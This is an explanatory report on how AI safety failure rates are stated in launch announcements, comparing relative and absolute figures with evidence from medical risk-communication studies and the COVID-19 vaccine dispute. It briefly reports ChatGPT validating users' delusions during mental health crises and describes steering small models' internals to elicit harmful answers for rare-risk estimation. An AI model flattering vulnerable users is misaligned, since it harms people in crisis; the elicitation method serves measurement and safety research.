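Growth in users doesn't make ChatGPT more dangerous for any one person, so the rate is more useful to someone deciding whether to use it. A health service planning for people in crisis needs to know the number of people affected.

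### The chance and severity of harm

The last two factors turn failures into harm, and the public evidence on them comes mostly from individual cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that identified nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those users were hospitalised and three died. These cases show that severe harm occurs, but not how often, because reporters are far more likely to hear about a death than about a bad response that someone ignored, and nobody knows how many failures there were. It is also hard to establish what would have happened without the chatbot.

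Even a tiny chance of harm per failure can matter at this scale. At 120,000 failures a week, ChatGPT would fail about 6.2 million times a year. If one in 100,000 of those failures seriously harmed someone, about 62 people would be harmed each year, or about 22 after a 65% reduction. At one in a million, the reduction would be from about six people to two. Both probabilities are invented, and the tenfold difference between them changes the estimate as much as using a 10% failure rate instead of 1%.

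OpenAI's headline figure also combines mild and serious failures. A response that "does not fully comply" might encourage suicide, or it might be kind and sensible but omit a crisis line. If 12,000 of the 120,000 weekly failures were serious, a 65% reduction in the total could leave all of them or none.

The company has shown it can separate failures by severity. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can, instead of either answering in full or refusing. OpenAI then had an AI model rate the harm in each unsafe response as negligible, low, moderate or high. The scale combines the worst plausible outcome with its likelihood, so it covers the last two factors.

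On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe responses from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, were rated moderate or high in harm. For GPT-5 Thinking, the share was 14.7%, including 3.7 percentage points rated high. These are shares of the unsafe responses, so they don't show how often either model produced something dangerous. A model could lower its share by giving more unsafe responses rated below moderate. If GPT-5 Thinking had also given a third fewer unsafe responses than o3, its moderate- and high-harm responses would have fallen by 77%.

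Human reviewers provided both kinds of information for a different set of prompts, about illegal behaviour. They judged 15% of o3's responses unsafe or borderline unsafe, and 10% of GPT-5 Thinking's, a reduction of one third. The share they judged clearly unsafe fell by half. Those models differed in many ways besides the training method, so Yuan and colleagues also compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that method. Unsafe responses fell from 13% to 10%, or by 23%, and clearly unsafe ones fell by 33%. In both comparisons, counting all failures equally understated the improvement.

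The number of failures and the harm they cause can move in opposite directions. In the controlled comparison, the new method produced slightly more failures on malicious requests about illegal activity, but the researchers think these extra failures were probably less severe. An announcement that reported only the failure rate would have made the new method look worse on these requests.

### Very rare failures

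Severe failures may be so rare that an ordinary test never finds them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query. On average it produces one harmful output a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. At ChatGPT's 2 billion prompts a day, the same rate would mean 2,000 harmful outputs.

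Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. The researchers put 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks, to five small models with public weights. When the models always chose the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. Between the same two tests, the rate rose from 1.6% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1% to 27% for Phi-4.

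Most of the answers to those questions were still safe, so the 74% is not a failure rate. But 10,000 users may each ask the same question once, which gives the model as many chances to fail as the experiment did, even though no ordinary user would ask it 10,000 times. A test with one response per question will almost always miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

Sampling every question thousands of times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, a standard statistical method for rare events:

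1. Alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often.
2. Collect answers from the altered model and have a grader mark the harmful ones.
3. Weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers.

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Asking the original model 500 times would probably have produced no failures. In the researchers' tests, the method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

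Outsiders can't use the method to check launch claims about ChatGPT because they would need access to the model's internals, and the researchers haven't shown that it works on models of that size. Rephrasing a question, without any attempt to trick the model, could also change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate rate for one phrasing is a poor guide to the rate for everyone who asks about the same thing. However, the researchers found that estimates for many questions together could predict the average and worst-case risk on new ones.

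### Calls for regular figures

One set of prevalence figures can't show a trend. The day after OpenAI published its estimates, Steven Adler, who had led the company's product safety team in 2021, responded in a *New York Times* opinion article, syndicated by DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He welcomed the statistics as a small step but objected that OpenAI had left out the earlier figures needed to judge whether anything had improved. He proposed regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, like those social media companies already publish for other harms.

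The objection is right about prevalence, for which OpenAI gave no earlier figures. It is less fair on failures, since the 65–80% reduction does compare the new model with August's, although OpenAI did not give the underlying rates. Adler had earlier warned, in a passage Raicu quotes, that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. A fixed publication schedule would help because a company could not wait for a good result. Changing methods would still be a problem, since a later drop in prevalence could come from a new detector.

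In June 2026, *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) described how much the public, clinicians and policymakers still did not know about the subject. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report on violence prevention and other safety issues every six months. The first edition, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. So far OpenAI has published only the announcement, which contains no failure rates or prevalence figures.

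It does contain one count, of "over 200" referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals involved. Even with those figures, the count would be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users threatened violence, or if OpenAI got better at noticing such threats or started referring less serious cases.

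OpenAI already publishes counts of this kind for child safety every six months. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child exploitation cases, between January and June 2026. That number measures what the company detected and reported, and it is weak evidence of how often its models failed.

Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user fixates on violence. Those chats will then contain fewer messages, so the share of violent messages could fall even if the number of violent users stayed the same. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work, but according to Rijo it has not listed the measures that the report will include.

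## What experiments show about how readers take each format

A developer can describe one safety result as a relative reduction, an absolute reduction or a pair of rates, and all three can be accurate. Since at least the early 1990s, medical researchers have tested whether the choice changes what readers believe. They usually assign doctors or patients at random to read the same trial result in different formats, then ask them how effective the treatment seems and whether they would use it.

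### The Cochrane review

*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Akl and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 35 studies with 83 comparisons between formats. It was published by Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. For treatments, the review compared relative reductions, absolute reductions and the number needed to treat, which is how many people must take a drug to prevent one bad outcome.

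The reviewers combined studies that used different rating scales by calculating *standardised mean differences*. Each is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. In the table, a positive number means the first format scored higher, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of the benefit | Persuasiveness |
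|---|---|---|---|
| Relative against absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction against number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations means the average reader of a relative reduction was more persuaded than about 75% of those who read an absolute one. Readers also saw relative reductions as larger, though the confidence interval for that result almost reaches zero. They had the most trouble with the number needed to treat. For the fall in serious flags from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the equivalent would be "one fewer flag for every 1,400 tasks", and a developer has little reason to report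 it that way.

The review found almost no difference in how well people understood relative and absolute reductions. Only three studies tested this, according to Understanding Uncertainty's *"Official": it does matter how risk statistics are presented*, a commentary by a statistician surprised by the result. The interval also includes a moderate advantage for either format. A later systematic review, *Evidence based risk communication*, found that absolute reductions gave patients a more accurate picture, but most of its studies were small and their methods varied widely.

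Cochrane found no overall difference between health professionals and consumers, so professional training didn't seem to protect readers. The reviewers rated the evidence moderate in quality, partly because the studies measured ratings and hypothetical choices rather than what people actually did. None of the studies involved policymakers.

The review also left open which format leads to the best decisions. A persuasive format isn't necessarily bad, because some people may undervalue a treatment until they read about it in relative terms. To settle this, researchers would need to know each person's values and check which format leads people to choose in line with them. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, a trial on decisions about statins, defines values as the importance someone gives to a treatment's good and bad effects.

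I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes a study that compared readers who saw a new drug's benefit in a single format with readers who had full information. Those who saw only a relative reduction in deaths had 4.4 times the odds of rating the new drug as more effective. Those who saw death rates answered much like the fully informed readers, with an odds ratio of 0.89, while the ratio for those who saw survival rates was 0.45. If half of the fully informed readers had rated the drug as more effective, the corresponding shares would be about 81% with the relative reduction, 47% with death rates and 31% with survival rates.

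The low figure for survival rates shows that absolute figures can sway readers too. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* gives a starker example. In that study, 68% of general practitioners said they would take medication to reduce their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, but only 18% said they would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same benefit. Similarly, OpenAI's claim that errors are "30%rel less common" can be restated as a rise from 91 to 94 error-free answers in 100.

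### What one group of doctors read

*Influence of method of reporting study results on decision of physicians* (Bucher, Weinbacher and Gyr, 1994) reports one of the early trials with doctors. The researchers mailed questionnaires about cholesterol drugs to 802 general practitioners and internists in German-speaking Switzerland, and 499 completed them. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, read that a drug reduced the relative risk of a heart attack by 34%. The other half read that it prevented 14 heart attacks per 1,000 patients over five years. Both groups also read that 71 patients had to take the drug for five years to prevent one heart attack. The questionnaire presented these figures as results of separate trials, but they all came from the same one.

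The doctors rated each result on a scale from −5 (harmful) to 5 (beneficial). On average, "34%" scored 0.45 points higher than "14 per 1,000". Doctors who had read "34%" then rated the "71 patients" version 1.39 points lower, although it described the same benefit.

The doctors also rated, on a seven-point scale, how inclined they were to treat a 55-year-old man whose cholesterol had stayed high despite a diet. Their ratings were 0.54 points higher with the relative version than with the absolute one, and 0.92 points higher than with the number needed to treat. Bucher and colleagues warn that these ratings don't show whether the doctors would have prescribed differently in practice.

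Nobody in the trial saw the base rate, but readers can calculate it from the two versions. If a 34% reduction equals 14 fewer heart attacks per 1,000 patients, the base rate was about 41 per 1,000. For fatal heart attacks, the doctors read either "26%" or "one per 1,000", which gives a base rate of about 4 per 1,000. The gap in perceived effectiveness between the two versions was 1.15 points for fatal heart attacks, more than twice the gap for the first outcome. We would expect this if relative figures exaggerate most when the outcome is rare, but two outcomes can't establish a pattern.

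The trial compared a percentage change with a percentage-point change, neither of which shows the underlying rates. Other experiments gave one group both rates. An earlier meta-analysis of 31 experiments found that people consistently rated treatments more favourably when the effects were described in relative terms, but the size of this difference varied widely. Much of the variation came from the exact wording of the relative and absolute versions, so the averages in the Cochrane table are a poor guide to how readers will respond to any particular sentence.

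### A safer version of the same product

A launch announcement usually compares a new version of a product with an old one. Stone, Yates and Parker (1994), in *Risk Communication*, tested a similar situation with consumer goods. Participants learned the price and risk of a standard product, then said how much they would pay for an improved version that was identical except for a lower risk. They were willing to pay more for the safer product when they read that it halved the risk than when they read the two risks themselves. The two descriptions are close to "82% less likely" and "from X to Y" in a launch announcement.

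Stone, Sieck and colleagues (2003) investigated a possible reason in *Foreground:background salience*. They told 269 students that 30 in 5,000 users of a standard toothpaste would develop serious gum disease, compared with 15 in 5,000 users of an improved one. One group saw the 30 and the 15 as numbers, and another saw them as rows of asterisks. A third group saw pie charts, which also showed the thousands of users who would stay healthy.

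Students who saw asterisks offered 61 cents more for the improved toothpaste than those who saw pie charts. Those who saw plain numbers offered 41 cents more than the pie-chart group and 21 cents less than the asterisk group, though the 21-cent difference could be due to chance. Stone and colleagues conclude that people will pay more when a display draws attention to those harmed (the foreground) and away from everyone at risk (the background). A relative reduction arguably shifts attention more completely than asterisks do, because it keeps the ratio of 15 to 30 and omits the 5,000 at risk.

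The paper also describes earlier experiments in which people's answers depended on which of two absolute figures they read. In a 1978 experiment by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, some participants read that driving without a seatbelt carries a 0.00001 chance of a disabling injury per trip, and others read that it carries a 0.33 chance over 50 years of driving. The two figures are equivalent for someone who makes about 40,000 trips in that time, but participants who read the second were more cautious. In another experiment, people were sometimes more cautious when they read "600 out of 1,000,000 people will die" than when they read the same risk as a probability.

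### Whether adding the base rate is enough

The simplest way to fix a relative claim is to add the base rate. In an experiment with messages about flu vaccination, readers of the relative version without a base rate were more satisfied with the message, thought the vaccine more effective and were more likely to want it than readers of the absolute version. When the base rate was added, these differences were no longer apparent, and people estimated the risks more accurately.

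*Communicating clinical trial outcomes* (Marcatto, Rolison and Ferrante, 2013) reports a different result with 95 doctors at an Italian hospital. Each doctor read one of three descriptions of a fictitious drug for high blood pressure, then rated it from −3 to 3.

| What the doctors read about deaths over five years | Effectiveness | Willingness to prescribe |
|---|---|---|
| Down by 20.3% | 2.07 | 1.73 |
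| Down by 20.3%, with a control-group rate of 7.8% | 2.24 | 2.06 |
| From 7.8% to 6.3%, a "1.5% reduction" | 1.22 | 1.19 |

The second and third descriptions contain the same information, since a doctor can work out either from the other, but the third scored about a point lower for effectiveness. Adding the base rate to the relative figure didn't lower the ratings. The groups had only about 30 doctors each, but the 95% interval for the effect, calculated from the published averages, runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.5, so the base rate probably removed little of the gap.

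Part of the gap may come from an ambiguity in the third description. The "1.5% reduction" means 1.5 percentage points, but a hurried doctor could have read it as a relative reduction and concluded that the drug hardly worked. There is also no correct rating for a drug that lowers mortality from 7.8% to 6.3%, so the experiment shows that doctors gave inconsistent answers but not which answers were too high or too low. Marcatto and colleagues nevertheless treat the higher scores as a bias.

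Covey (2008), in *Effects of presenting baseline risk information on people's reactions*, suggests when a base rate helps. In the first of two experiments, 180 people rated treatments one at a time, and giving the base rate made no significant difference. In the second, 100 people chose between a treatment with the larger relative reduction and one with the larger absolute reduction. For instance, one drug might cut a risk from 2% to 1% and another from 20% to 15%. The first has twice the relative reduction, but the second prevents five times as many cases.

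When participants saw the base rate, their preference for the treatment with the larger relative reduction was much weaker, but they still didn't significantly favour the one with the greater absolute benefit. They did better when they saw absolute figures.

Readers who are given a base rate also have to do a calculation, and many get it wrong. In a later experiment, people had to work out the risk after treatment from a base rate and a relative change. Many mistook the relative reduction for an absolute one. For example, a 30% relative reduction lowers a 40% risk to 28%, but someone making this mistake would subtract 30 from 40 and answer 10%. People did better when the base rate was given as a frequency, such as 400 in 1,000, whether their number skills were weak or strong.

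When a claim gives both rates, readers don't have to work out one from the other and a relative reduction. A review cited in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* found that people judged a treatment more accurately when given the percentages with and without it than when given a relative reduction and a base rate.

Some evidence also supports giving both formats. *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease*, a 2024 review, describes a decision aid that shows patients their absolute and relative risks of death. Patients who used it learned more about those risks than patients who received standard education, but the two groups' treatment preferences did not differ. The comparison can't separate the effect of giving both formats from the effect of the rest of the aid.

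### How often medical reports leave out the rates

Medical authors often omit the absolute figures as well. Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2006), in *Ratio measures in leading medical journals*, examined 222 articles from six prominent journals whose abstracts, the summaries at the front, gave a relative measure. They looked for the rates behind the first such measure in each abstract:

- in the abstract: 72 articles (32%)
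- elsewhere in the article: 72 (32%)
- nowhere, but possible to calculate: 49 (22%)
- nowhere, and impossible to calculate: 29 (13%)

OpenAI's claim about errors in GPT-5.2 would belong in the second group because the two rates are in the page's appendix. The "82% less likely" claim would belong in the third group at best, since readers have to estimate its rates from a chart.

Absolute rates appeared in 62% of abstracts for randomised trials, compared with 21% for observational studies. Schwartz and colleagues think this may be because reporting rules for trials ask for absolute numbers. They also regard their sample as a best case, because less prestigious journals have fewer editors and statisticians.

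More recent counts don't suggest the problem has gone away. *Outcome measures reported in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* examined 334 abstracts from five leading journals in 2016. Of the 182 that gave a relative measure, only 13 (7%) also gave an absolute difference or the raw data. The earlier survey's figure for trials was 62%, but the two aren't comparable, partly because the later survey included hazard ratios, which Schwartz and colleagues left out.

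*A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* cites a survey of systematic reviews in three top medical journals, which found that about a third used different formats for benefits and harms. An author can make a treatment look better by giving its benefits as relative reductions and its side effects as small absolute increases. A launch page could do the same for a model by giving its improvements in relative terms and its regressions in absolute terms.

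News reports often leave out the absolute figures too. According to Marcatto and colleagues, a 2000 survey by Moynihan and colleagues found that 83% of media reports described risk reductions only in relative terms. A journalist working from an abstract or launch page that omits the absolute rates would have to look for them elsewhere.

### The 1995 pill scare

On October 19, 1995, the UK Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills carried twice the risk of blood clots in the veins as older pills. The media covered the warning heavily, and many women changed their contraception or stopped using it. "Twice the risk" is a relative increase of 100%. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues later put the absolute increase at about one extra case for every 7,000 women.

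Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, estimated the effects by comparing pregnancies that began just before and just after the announcement. In the following five months, conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by about 9% and births by 6–7%, mostly among women under 25 and women of lower socioeconomic status. The Independent reported that the abortion rate rose by 1.5 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, or 10%, from 14.5 in October 1995 to 16 in June 1996.

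Given the timing, the warning probably caused much of this rise. Del Bono and colleagues had to assume that women who conceived shortly before the date were otherwise similar to those who conceived shortly after it, and they didn't know which women had heard the news. ONS, the UK's statistics office, is more cautious and says only that such scares "may have led" women to use less reliable contraception or none, but it notes that conceptions also rose during earlier pill scares in 1976–77, 1983 and 1986.

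It is much less certain that the relative format was the cause. The committee issued only one warning, in one format, so nobody knows how many women would have stopped taking the pill if the warning had said "one extra case in 7,000". An official warning with heavy press coverage could have frightened people however it was worded.

The warning also described a real risk. Del Bono and colleagues call the results behind it "later disproved", but *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*, a French study, reports that research since 1995 has shown a higher risk of clots with third-generation pills. The case is good evidence that a true statement about a rare risk can have large consequences, but weaker evidence about the effect of using relative figures.

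### What carries over to AI launches

None of these experiments used a claim about an AI model. The finding most likely to apply to such claims is that an improvement looks larger when stated as a relative reduction than as a pair of rates. Researchers found this effect among both doctors and patients, and for consumer products like toothpaste as well as medicines, so it probably affects readers of launch pages too.

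In experiments with probabilities from 0.1% to 40%, displays that showed only the people harmed raised perceived risk most when the probability was small and the reduction large. The effect might be even stronger for AI, because launch announcements tend to advertise large reductions and the rates for most kinds of harmful response in OpenAI's production figures are well below 0.1%.

The findings on persuasion are harder to apply to launch pages. A patient decides whether to take a drug and experiences both its benefits and its side effects. Most people who read a launch page are forming an opinion of a company rather than deciding whether to accept a risk themselves. Some may be choosing a model for a school or an office, where its failures will affect other people.

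In *Proportion Dominance* (2006), Bartels asked people whether they would rather save 225 lives out of 300 or 230 out of 920. The second option saves five more people but a much smaller share. Bartels calls the tendency to favour the larger share "proportion dominance" and treats it as general but variable. So relative figures can probably influence readers with nothing personal at stake, though by how much is unclear.

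The largest obstacle is that the base rate on a launch page usually comes from challenging prompts, and for GPT-5.1 those rates were more than 100 times the rates in actual use. The 7.8% in Marcatto's experiment, by contrast, was the death rate among men like those the doctors might treat. A launch page that says "from 50% to 9%" gives both levels, in line with the medical findings, but a reader may conclude that the old model failed in half of all conversations. People in the medical experiments saw either a relevant base rate or none, so the results can't show whether a misleading one is better than none.

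The outcomes differ too. Readers know what a death or a broken hip is, but AI "failures" vary widely in severity, so someone who reads the rates correctly could still misjudge the harm.

### An experiment that would settle more of this

Researchers could test launch claims directly by writing an announcement for a fictitious model and assigning readers at random to different versions of one sentence. Suppose the model's failure rate fell from 50% to 9% on challenging prompts, and from 50 to 20 per 100,000 responses in use. The versions could give:

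- only "82% less likely"
- "82% less likely" with the test's base rate
- both test rates
- both test rates, with a warning that the prompts are unusually difficult
- both rates in use, per 100,000 responses
- both pairs of rates, with labels

Each reader would estimate how many of 100,000 ordinary responses from each model are failures. The correct answers are 50 and 20, so the results would be easier to interpret than ratings of effectiveness. Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) also tested comprehension in *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*. They gave dentists ten minutes to read about a treatment's benefit, either in absolute numbers or as a relative reduction, and answer five questions.

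The researchers should also vary the size of the improvement. Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008) did this in *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, with 1,519 Danes who each read about a drug that cut heart attack risk by between 10% and 60%. If readers react in the same way to "30% less likely" and "82% less likely", they are responding to the claim of an improvement and ignoring its size.

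Readers could then choose between two models side by side, since the base rate helped with such choices in Covey's experiments. To measure behaviour, the researchers could let people use a model that makes occasional mistakes and count how often they check its answers. An 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.2 between two versions would require about 390 readers per version, or about 2,400 for six versions. That difference is less than a third of the effect on persuasiveness in the Cochrane review.

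Comparing the first and third versions would matter most to developers who already publish their test rates. If readers of "from 50% to 9%" guess that thousands of ordinary responses in every 100,000 are failures, while readers of "82% less likely" guess far fewer, the fuller disclosure would give readers a less accurate picture of ordinary use. The fourth version would show whether a one-sentence warning is enough to prevent that.

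## When an absolute figure misleads

Absolute figures can also mislead readers, even when they don't come from unusually hard prompts. In 2021, social media users cited absolute figures for COVID-19 vaccines as proof that the vaccines barely worked. The figures came from real trials, and the debate over them includes the best argument for relative figures.

### The COVID-19 vaccine dispute

Vaccine trials usually report efficacy as a relative reduction, or how much less often vaccinated participants fell ill than those given a placebo. *COVID-19 vaccine efficacy and effectiveness* (Olliaro, Torreele and Vaillant, 2021), a comment article in *Lancet Microbe*, gives the absolute reductions alongside the relative ones. The last column of the table, added for this report, multiplies each relative reduction by the same risk, 2%.

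| Vaccine | Relative reduction | Risk without the vaccine | Absolute reduction | Absolute reduction at a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | 95% | 0.9% | 0.84 points | 1.9 points |
| Moderna | 94% | 1.4% | 1.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Gamaleya (Sputnik V) | 90% | 1.0% | 0.93 points | 1.8 points |
| Johnson & Johnson | 67% | 1.8% | 1.2 points | 1.3 points |
| AstraZeneca–Oxford | 67% | 1.9% | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

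Pfizer's vaccine has the largest relative risk reduction and the smallest absolute one. Olliaro and colleagues argued that relative figures alone bias readers because they leave out the background risk, which varies between places and over time. They wanted governments to see both figures before choosing vaccines to buy. Brown (2021) had made a similar complaint in *Outcome Reporting Bias in COVID-19 mRNA Vaccine Clinical Trials*. Brown (2022) went further in *Relative risk reduction*, calling the relative figure "misinformative" and the absolute one more precise and reliable.

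Correia and Matias (2021), in *COVID-19 vaccines*, replied that the number needed to treat, and so the absolute reduction, is a property of the population rather than the treatment. A vaccine tested where the virus is common will prevent more cases than an equally good one tested where it is rare. In their view, the real reporting bias is comparing vaccines across trials by absolute reduction. They advised doctors to multiply the relative reduction by their own patients' risk. The last column does this for a population at 2% risk, and the ranking again matches the one by relative reduction.

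An absolute figure misled people choosing between Covid vaccines. Lau and Aw (2022), in *Considerations in Understanding Vaccine Effectiveness*, write that Moderna's larger absolute reduction in risk made it the preferred vaccine in certain regions. Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines had almost the same relative reduction, and Moderna's absolute reduction was larger because unvaccinated people in its trial were about 1.5 times as likely to fall ill as those in Pfizer's.

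Pfizer's trial shows how much an absolute figure depends on timing. In the first analysis, 162 of 18,325 people in the placebo group fell ill, compared with 8 of 18,198 in the vaccine group. The trial had then followed participants for an average of about 46 days, starting a week after the second dose. By March 2021 the average was about 106 days, and unvaccinated participants were falling ill at about twice the earlier daily rate. The counts were now 850 of 21,096 and 77 of 20,998:

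- relative reduction: from 95% to 91%
- absolute reduction: from 0.84 to 3.7 percentage points

Judged by the absolute figure, the vaccine had become more than four times as good, when its protection had in fact declined slightly.

This makes it hard to accept Brown's claim that the absolute reduction is more reliable. Brown calculated a reduction of 0.7 points for the first analysis, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.83. Even the 0.84 that Olliaro and colleagues calculated from the same cases is outside that interval, because they divided by the smaller group included in the efficacy analysis, while Brown divided by everyone who received an injection. The interval accounts for chance, but not for a different denominator or a longer trial.

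An absolute figure also depends on how a case is defined. In Johnson & Johnson's trial, counting all cases instead of only centrally confirmed ones raised the risk without the vaccine from 1.8% to 2.4%. The relative reduction stayed at 66–67%, but the absolute reduction grew by about a third.

Correia and Matias overstated their case too, by calling the relative reduction an intrinsic property of a treatment. In Pfizer's trial, the relative reduction fell from 96% in the first two months after vaccination to 84% after four months. Lau and Aw report that protection against infection fell from 90% to about 80% when the Delta variant became dominant. A relative reduction therefore needs to be reported with a date and a variant. The relative reduction still changed far less than the absolute reduction did.

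### How the absolute figures spread

*Covid-19 vaccines are very effective* (Full Fact, 2021) quotes an Instagram post that listed the vaccines' absolute risk reductions and concluded, "So basically NO prevention". The post confused percentage points with per cent, so it treated a fall from 0.88% to 0.04% as a fall of 0.8%. Olliaro told Reuters that it was "extremely disappointing to see how information can be twisted" and that the vaccines were good public health interventions.

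Reuters also reported an example that explains the error. If 200 of 20,000 unvaccinated people fall ill and none of 20,000 vaccinated people do, the vaccine is 100% effective, but the absolute reduction is only 1 percentage point. No vaccine could achieve a larger reduction in that group, because an absolute reduction can't exceed the base rate. In the first analysis of Pfizer's trial, no vaccine could have achieved more than 0.88 points, and Pfizer's achieved 0.84.

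The misreading persists. The Conversation describes a lawsuit in which the claimants cited a 1.2% absolute reduction against AstraZeneca's claim of about 70% efficacy. The 2026 review *Toxicological Vulnerabilities and Emerging Safety Signals in Modified mRNA Vaccine Technology* still calls Pfizer's 0.7% absolute reduction "a very marginal gain".

An absolute reduction is therefore meaningful only with its population and period. With both, a reader can make comparisons that ratios don't allow. *Understanding and communicating epidemiological measures of risk and benefit* reports that people aged 12 to 39 were 3.75 times as likely to develop heart inflammation in the three weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. A reader can't weigh that ratio against a claim that a vaccine is "95% effective". In absolute terms, the increase was about 6 cases per million doses, while Pfizer's vaccine prevented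 about 8,400 cases of COVID-19 per million people in roughly seven weeks. The groups and the severity of the illnesses differ, but the two numbers are at least in similar units.

### Population and period for a language model

For a model, the population is the set of prompts. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe the prompts in many safety tests as a "deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". An absolute change measured on such prompts can be very different from the change in ordinary use, even when the relative change is roughly right.

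On challenging prompts, the rate of hateful responses rose from 2.1% for GPT-5.2 to 5.7% for GPT-5.4. Someone who applied this 3.6-point rise to everyday use would expect 3,600 more hateful responses per 100,000, but the actual increase was 21. The relative increases were much closer, with the rate becoming 2.7 times as high on the test and 2.2 times as high in everyday use. This is the strongest practical argument for relative figures in launch announcements, though it fails when the test rate and the everyday rate move in opposite directions, as they did for sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

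The closest thing to a trial's period is the number of uses that a rate covers. Suppose a model's failure rate falls from one in 10,000 responses to one in 100,000, failures are independent, and a typical user gets 1,000 responses a year:

- per response: from 0.01% to 0.001%, down 0.009 points
- per user per year: from 9.5% to 1.0%, down 8.5 points

The relative reduction is about 90% in both lines. The absolute reduction is almost a thousand times larger in the second, although the model and its improvement are the same.

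The levels matter as well, since "down 10 points" could describe a fall from 12% to 2% or from 50% to 40%.

### Rare failures

When failures are rare, an absolute comparison can hide a large improvement. In a table rounded to one decimal place, 0.01% and 0.001% both appear as 0.0%. But at ChatGPT's reported 2 billion prompts a day, the lower rate would mean 180,000 fewer failures a day.

PolitiFact checked an Instagram post which said that Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine reduced severe symptoms or hospitalisation "by 0.1%". The trial had found 96.7% protection against severe disease. PolitiFact rated the post mostly false and called the calculation flawed, but the absolute reduction was close to the post's figure, at about 0.13 percentage points, with 30 severe cases in the placebo group and one in the vaccine group. The post was misleading because most people would read "reduces by 0.1%" as a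 relative reduction. Among 100 million people with the same risk, a reduction of 0.13 points would prevent about 130,000 severe cases.

Multiplying a rate by a huge population can make almost anything look important, so the severity of the outcome matters too. A tenfold fall in clumsy refusals, from 0.01% to 0.001%, probably doesn't deserve attention, but the same fall in responses that help someone build a weapon does at almost any base rate.

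### Why OpenAI's forecasters measure errors as ratios

Williams and colleagues faced the same choice of scale when they scored their forecasts of failure rates. For most of their analysis, they divided the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. They say they care less about absolute errors than about large multiplicative ones, which change how common a harm appears to be.

Two of their forecasts for GPT-5.4 can test that reasoning. The rates are per 100,000 responses:

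| Category | Forecast | Actual | Error as a ratio | Error as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times | 3.3 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 times | 26.9 |

The extremism forecast was worse by ratio, but the harassment forecast was about eight times worse by difference. For predicting total harm, the ratio ranks the two correctly only if an extremist response does more than eight times as much harm as a harassing one. That is plausible here, but rarer failures aren't always more severe, and a ratio gives a doubling of "calculator hacking" the same weight as a doubling of self-harm failures. It also gives equal weight to forecasts that are too low and too high, although underestimating a danger is usually the worse mistake.

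Ratios also become unstable when counts are small. The largest relative change in OpenAI's production data was in extremist responses, which rose from 0.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1. If OpenAI graded about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.1, the rate of 2.0 represents about four responses. The researchers added half a failure to each count to avoid dividing by zero.

The formal statistical tests instead used a score based on how surprising the actual counts would be if the forecast were right. On that score, the harassment error is about three times as large as the extremism error, which reverses the order given by the ratio. The ratio is useful for noticing that a rare failure is becoming common, but it doesn't work well for adding up harm across categories.

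### Safer than before, or safe enough

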